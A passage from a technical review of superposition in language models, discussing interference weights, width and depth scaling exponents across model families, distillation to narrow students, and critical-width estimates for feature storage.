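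This pattern is roughly what the theory predicts. Any given two-word expression is rare, and two such expressions seldom end on the same token, so their features can share neurons with little interference. French text continues for many tokens and affects nearly every prediction, so its feature warrants more of the model's capacity. But this explanation came after the observation, and a real test would need to measure the frequency and importance of many features in advance.

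Neurons are also different from dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several features even in a network with enough dimensions for all of them, so a shared neuron isn't proof of superposition. The months and Roman numerals in the word autoencoder are better evidence about dimensions, but they aren't evidence about neurons in a language model.

### Interference in the weights

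Superposition also affects the connections between features. Suppose two layers each store more features than they have dimensions. Multiplying out the weights between them gives a "virtual" weight from each feature in one layer to each feature in the other. Because the feature directions overlap, many of these weights are nonzero even where a connection serves no purpose. Olah and colleagues call these unneeded weights interference weights.

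The original toy model is a simple example because its task is to connect every feature to itself. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the virtual weights are the 10,000 entries of WᵀW, but the task needs only the 100 on the diagonal. When Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

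Researchers could use this pattern to detect superposition in real models without estimating feature frequencies. In the one-layer transformer of Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the weights from SAE latents to output tokens showed a similar pattern. Some weights were similar across two separately trained models, but many others differed. This is only tentative evidence that language models have interference weights too. Olah and colleagues stopped training their toy networks early because this made the plots look more like those of the language model. Errors in the SAE could also cause the weights to differ between models.

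Weight size alone doesn't separate useful connections from interference. For a latent that responds to base64 (a way of writing data as text), useful and interfering weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder toy network in which features in one layer had to activate other features in the next, and compared two definitions of interference. One is the difference between a weight's actual value and the value it would have if the network had enough room for all features. The other is based on how much removing the weight changes the loss.

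*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used a toy network of this kind to test a method that learns to rank weights by usefulness. The network had a lower loss with only its top-ranked weights than with all of them, so at least some interference weights were harmful. But the network's features did not have the correlations found in real text.

The two definitions can give different results when features are correlated. In the word autoencoder, the connection from "December" to "Christmas" is interference under the first definition, because a network wide enough to read each word directly would not have it. But removing the connection would make the reconstruction of "Christmas" worse in most passages, so it is useful under the second. If language models also use correlations this way, deleting everything that is interference under the first definition could remove connections they rely on.

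## Comparing language models of different widths

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested inferring feature statistics from how loss changes with model size, and this method avoids the weaknesses of SAEs. Liu and colleagues applied it to published models, alongside their toy experiments. They used four families: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and the four sizes of GPT-2.

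### Measurements on four model families

Liu and colleagues needed features they could count to apply the toy model, so they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The number of features, n, is therefore the vocabulary size, which is at least 50,000. The feature directions are the rows of the output matrix, which has one row per token. The model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of its row with the final activation.

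Liu and colleagues counted token frequencies in four text collections with each model family's tokenizer, using a million tokens per count. The frequency exponent a was close to 1 in all 16 combinations of collection and tokenizer.

Liu and colleagues then looked at the output matrices. No token in any model had a vector of length zero, and the average length hardly changed with model size. Since a vector near zero marks a dropped feature in the toy model, they concluded that the language models represent every token and, because tokens far outnumber dimensions, are in strong superposition. After scaling all the vectors to length 1, they averaged the squared overlaps over all pairs of tokens. This average fell roughly as 1/m, as expected under strong superposition, but the points were too scattered to fit a line.

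For the loss, they ran each model on about 20 million tokens from each collection and fitted

L = C / m^b + constant

with the same C and the same width exponent b for every model. The constant differs for each combination of family and text collection. It has to absorb everything unrelated to model size, such as how unpredictable the text is. The fit gave b = 0.91 ± 0.04.

A second estimate comes from Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on model size and data. An earlier analysis found that its loss falls with the number of parameters N as N^(−0.35). Since N grows with width m as m^2.52 in these models, the width exponent is 2.52 × 0.35, or 0.88 ± 0.06.

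### Weak or strong superposition

If a is between 1 and 1.2, weak superposition predicts a width exponent of at most 0.2, and strong superposition predicts 1. Doubling the width would then reduce the width-dependent part of the loss by at most 13% under weak superposition and by 50% under strong superposition. The measured exponent of 0.91 corresponds to a 47% reduction.

One might object that the weak prediction assumes an unlimited number of features, while a vocabulary is finite. But the summed frequency of the tokens beyond rank m is proportional to

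m^(−(a−1)) − n^(−(a−1))

and the last term doesn't depend on m, so the fitted constant absorbs it. To produce an exponent of 0.91, weak superposition would need a = 1.91, far from any of the measured token frequencies. The uncertainty of the fit is probably larger than 0.04, because one model's losses on four collections are not independent. Even so, it would have to be many times larger to make the two regimes hard to tell apart.

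The vectors themselves are weaker evidence. As Guo and colleagues note, random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained output matrix would pass the same test. Training couldn't lower that average much anyway, since the lowest possible value for 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions is 0.92/m. Liu and colleagues used a more sensitive test on their toy networks, measuring how much the overlaps vary between pairs. Unless a was large, the overlaps of well-represented features varied less than those of random vectors. Applying this test to the output matrices would show whether training had spread the token vectors out.

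The lengths are hard to interpret for a different reason. A zero vector in the output matrix gives its token a score of zero in every context, which may be higher than the scores of many other tokens. To keep an unlikely token unlikely, the model has to give it a low score almost everywhere, which takes a nonzero vector. Liu and colleagues mention this effect as a possible reason why language models reach strong superposition without the negative weight decay that their toy networks needed. Because of the same effect, a token could have a long vector even if it never occurred in training, so length doesn't separate represented tokens from dropped ones as it does in the toy model.

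### Tokens are an easy case

Even if the models represent all tokens in strong superposition, they may not represent their hidden features that way. Only one token comes next, so output tokens are mutually exclusive and the number active is 1. With E = 1 and n = 50,000, the formula E log(n/E) gives a critical width of about 11. If we counted 50 plausible continuations as active at once, the critical width would be about 350. Every model in the study is wider than that. A layer with hundreds of active features needs much more width, so a model could easily have room for all its tokens but not for many of its concepts.

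The number of features, n, also differs. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models may favour strong superposition because m²/2 is larger than n, which makes it easier for all directions to be nearly perpendicular. For 50,000 tokens, 317 dimensions are enough to meet this condition, but it may not hold for concepts. At a width of 4,096, m²/2 is 8.4 million, and the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet already had about 12 million live latents. Failing the condition wouldn't necessarily change the exponent, though. Many of the toy networks failed it, with 1,000 features and fewer than 45 dimensions, and their exponents were still close to 1 when a was below 1.5.

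The step from overlaps to loss is also approximate. Liu and colleagues calculated the cross-entropy for a final activation that points exactly along the correct token's vector, which leaves out any error that earlier layers make in computing that activation. Shi and colleagues accept that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix, but say the measurements don't identify what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. They want to see whether interference predicts how the loss responds to deliberate changes in the width or the feature statistics.

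### Separating width from depth

Wider models usually also have more layers. The number of parameters N grows roughly as m²ℓ, where m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers, so if N grows as m^2.52, depth grows about as the square root of width. A width exponent measured across such models includes the effect of the extra layers.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They argued that designers choose model shapes that balance the loss from limited width against the loss from limited depth, so the two should fall at similar rates. They did not know how the loss from limited depth behaves, but they expected it to become important above 70 billion parameters, where models have mostly grown deeper rather than wider.

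Two later papers from the same group fitted width, depth and the amount of training data as separate terms, using losses reconstructed from the Chinchilla experiments. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 training runs and found exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. It attributes the depth exponent to most layers being similar and reducing error by averaging. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) used 235 runs, after dropping the ten with the least data, and found 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. These are not independent confirmations, since the data come from the same experiments, but they make it less likely that depth produced the original result.

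Liu and Gore go further and argue that the exponents are the same for all current language models: 1 for width, 1 for depth and 1/3 for training time. On this view, feature frequencies and details of the architecture change only the coefficients:

L = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + L_0

Here τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, and L_0 is the unavoidable loss. For Chinchilla, where the amount of data replaces τ, c_m is 381 and c_ℓ is 2.98. At a width of 4,096, limited width then accounts for about 0.09 nats of loss per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

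If Liu and Gore are right, the width exponent is nearly the same for a wide range of frequency curves, which is a problem for the 2022 proposal. We could infer from the exponent that the curve isn't very steep, but little else. The information about features would be in the coefficient c_m. In the toy model, more active features mean a higher loss at the same width, so c_m should depend on E, but nobody has a formula for converting one into the other in a language model. The coefficient also differs between model families (381 for Chinchilla and 539 for Pythia), and some of that difference could come from the text used to measure the loss.

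Some evidence contradicts the fixed exponents. They imply that the best ratio of width to depth is the same at every size, so the best depth should grow as N^(1/3). *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang et al., 2026) compared 152 shapes of small transformers and found that the best depth grew as N^0.46. If both parts of the loss are power laws, the depth exponent is only about 0.6 times the width exponent. However, the largest of these models had 50 million parameters, and they may be too small for the power laws to hold.

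Exponents measured in toy models may not hold in language models, as results on training time show. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained toy networks with 1,024 features in 128 to 512 dimensions. In the middle of training, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time, whatever the frequency exponent. This result is as robust as the 1/m law for width, but the loss of language models falls much more slowly, with an exponent of about 1/3. Liu and Gore attribute the slower rate to the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities and is absent from the toy networks.

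### Equal loss with different shapes

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that either models of the same size but different shapes learn different features, or superposition doesn't fully explain how they store them. Suppose model B is twice as wide as model A but has a quarter as many layers, so both have the same number of parameters. Earlier experiments had found that such models reach almost the same loss. If they have learned the same features, B must fit four times as many into each layer, or twice as many per dimension. More features per dimension require sparser features, but how often a feature occurs depends on the text, which is the same for both models.

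The argument relies on two doubtful assumptions, that each feature belongs to one layer and that models with equal loss have the same features. Transformer layers pass most of their activations on, so a feature can persist through many layers. Models of different widths can also have similar losses, because greater depth can make up for less width. With the Chinchilla coefficients, a model with 1,600 dimensions and 72 layers has 0.238 nats of loss from limited width and 0.041 from limited depth. A model with 3,200 dimensions and 18 layers has the same number of parameters, but 0.119 nats of loss from limited width and 0.166 from limited depth. The totals are 0.280 and 0.285, although the wider model has only half as much loss from limited width. Inferring how many features a model represents from its total loss therefore requires separating the loss due to width from the loss due to depth.

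### Theories without strong superposition

Some theories predict a width exponent of 1 without superposition. In these theories, a wider network averages more noisy copies of the same computation, so the error falls as 1/m, where m is the width. Liu and colleagues argue that such theories apply to networks with more capacity than their task requires, which is unlikely to be true of language models.

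The quantization model, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a more serious rival. It assumes that a network learns discrete skills, called quanta, from the most to the least frequently used, and that loss falls as a power law because the frequencies of the quanta follow one. To look for quanta in a small Pythia model, they grouped tokens whose predictions produced similar gradients. Such tokens would change the weights in similar ways, so they presumably depend on the same skill. The sizes of the clusters gave the frequency exponent of 1.24 mentioned earlier. This estimate is rough because the researchers had to choose the number of clusters and assigned each token to only one, although predicting a token may use many features.

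Liu and colleagues treat such theories as equivalent to weak superposition. The formulas are the same, but they can differ in what limits the number of learned features. In weak superposition it is the width. In the quantization model it can be the number of parameters, so that loss falls as N^(−(a−1)). Since N grows as m^2.52 in the Chinchilla models, the width exponent would be

2.52 × (a − 1)

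This exponent is 0.60 for a = 1.24 and reaches the measured 0.88 at a = 1.35. The measured exponent therefore rules out the theory that a network represents only its m most frequent features, but not every theory in which rare features are missing.

Varying width and depth independently could distinguish the two explanations. If only the number of parameters matters, then with a = 1.35 the loss should fall as m^(−0.70) when depth is fixed, and as ℓ^(−0.35) when width is fixed. The fits with separate terms gave a depth exponent near 1, which favours Liu and Gore's explanation. But most Chinchilla models have similar proportions, and Liu and Gore show that a formula containing only N and the amount of data also fits their losses well. A family of models with the same depth and training data but very different widths would be a better test.

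### Narrow students of a wider model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. If narrow students have to drop features, their loss should level off at a higher value than that of wide students. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) tested this with five students and Pythia-410M as the teacher, which has a width of 1,024. The teacher and all five students had 24 layers.

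| Student width | Final KL divergence from the teacher (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 128 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 0.586 |

Sarkar and Deka explain these values with a version of weak superposition in which a student keeps the teacher's most important features up to a limit and drops the others. They estimated the features from SAEs. In layer 12, 28,665 latents were live and an average of 218 were active (the L0), so they calculated that a student needs 1,065 dimensions, the critical width, to keep every feature. Their formula is equivalent to E log(n/E), with L0 in place of E and the number of live latents in place of n. The critical width therefore depends on the sparsity penalty they chose, because the penalty affects L0. For layer 8, the paper gives an L0 of about 7,400 in one place and 235 in another, which would give a critical width of 10,600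 or 1,150.

The predicted losses closely matched the measured ones (R² = 0.993) after they were multiplied by a fitted factor and added to a fitted constant, but the match is less impressive because the fit has two free parameters and only five data points. The test on toy networks is also hard to judge. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.93, but the abstract gives a median accuracy above 93%, while the main text lists 93.9% as the average percentage error.

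A bigger problem is that some of the differences between students may reflect how fast they learn rather than how many features they can represent. The student with a width of 1,024 has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could in principle copy the teacher exactly, and the theory attributes only 0.001 nats of its loss to missing features. Yet its loss is 0.586 nats, almost half that of the narrowest student. Sarkar and Deka call the remainder an architectural baseline, but short training is a likelier explanation. The students saw about half a billion tokens, compared with almost 300 billion for the teacher, and training the narrowest student for a third longer lowered its loss by another 2.8%. Learning speed may also partly explain the width exponent of 0.47 that Sarkar and Deka fitted, which lies between the predictions for weak and strong superposition.

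Sarkar and Deka also trained linear classifiers to detect six properties of a text, such as whether it is in French or about sport. Accuracy changed by an average of only 1.3 percentage points between the teacher and the narrowest student. Even a model with 128 dimensions represents common topics, as expected in both regimes. Checking whether narrow students lack rare features would require looking for the teacher's rare latents in each student. They leave this to future work, although it would test weak superposition more directly than any loss curve.

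### Real widths and the critical width

The estimates of E allow a more direct comparison with real models. According to the toy theory, a network represents all its features once its width exceeds about E log(n/E).

| Active count E | Critical width for a million features | Critical width for a billion features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 920 | 1,610 |
| 200 | 1,700 | 3,090 |
| 500 | 3,800 | 7,250 |
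| 1,000 | 6,900 | 13,800 |

Multiplying the number of features by a thousand at most doubles the critical width, while multiplying E by ten makes it seven to nine times as large. If E is between 200 and 500 and there are a million features, GPT-2 small (768 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024) are too narrow to represent them all, and Qwen2.5-72B (8,192) is wide enough. Whether Gemma-2-2b is wide enough again depends on where E falls in that range. With E = 1,000 and a billion features, even Qwen2.5-72B would be too narrow.

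These widths could all be off by a constant factor, which the theory doesn't determine for language models. In the toy networks of Guo and colleagues, formula and experiment differed by a factor of roughly 1.3. A factor of that size would raise the range of 1,700 to 3,800 to about 2,200 to 4,900.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, set a stricter requirement, that every feature can be read to within a fixed error on every possible input with at most k active features. If the decoder can solve for the active features jointly, a width proportional to k log(n/k) is enough, which is the same form as the critical width. If it has to read each feature with a single dot product, a width proportional to k² log n is enough, and the required width grows almost as fast as k². For 100 active features out of a million, the two formulas give about 920 and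 138,000, ignoring constant factors. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to the dot product hardly helps. The next layer of a network reads its input in roughly this way, so at first sight all current models are far too narrow.

The guarantee is so demanding because it covers the worst case, where all the interference has the same sign. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 1/64. The total interference from 200 active features with value 1 is typically about 0.22 if the signs are random, but 3.1 if they all agree. Training minimises the average loss, so the readout can fail on some inputs as long as they are rare. The proof that a width of almost k² is necessary also requires the number of features, n, to be very large. For a permitted error of 0.5, n has to exceed 20k³, which is 20 million when k = 100, so the proof doesn't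 rule out narrower layers for a million features.

The need to compute features may limit n more than the need to store them. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit for networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. If such a network must be able to compute any selection from a large family of simple logical features, the number it can compute at once grows at most as m²/log m, because each feature uses parameters. Ignoring constant factors, m²/log m is about two million for a width of 4,096. Specialised features could use fewer parameters, but the result suggests that the column for a million features is more realistic than the one for a billion.

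The critical widths are hard to reconcile with the measured width exponent. In the toy model, loss falls as 1/m only above the critical width and changes much more slowly below it. Liu and colleagues found losses close to a straight line in 1/m for families that start at about 500 dimensions. If hidden features caused this and there are a million of them, E could be at most about 50, a quarter of the lowest estimate for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. With an E of 200 to 500, the loss curves should bend somewhere between 1,700 and 3,800 dimensions. Liu and Gore excluded the two smallest Pythia models from their fit because they had not yet reached the expected behaviour, but those models have only 512 and 768 dimensions. Perhaps smaller models use a simpler set of features, so E varies with model size. Or the 1/m law may come mainly from the output tokens, whose critical width is so small that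 every model exceeds it. In that case, we could learn almost nothing from the width exponent about the hidden features that the toy model was meant to explain.
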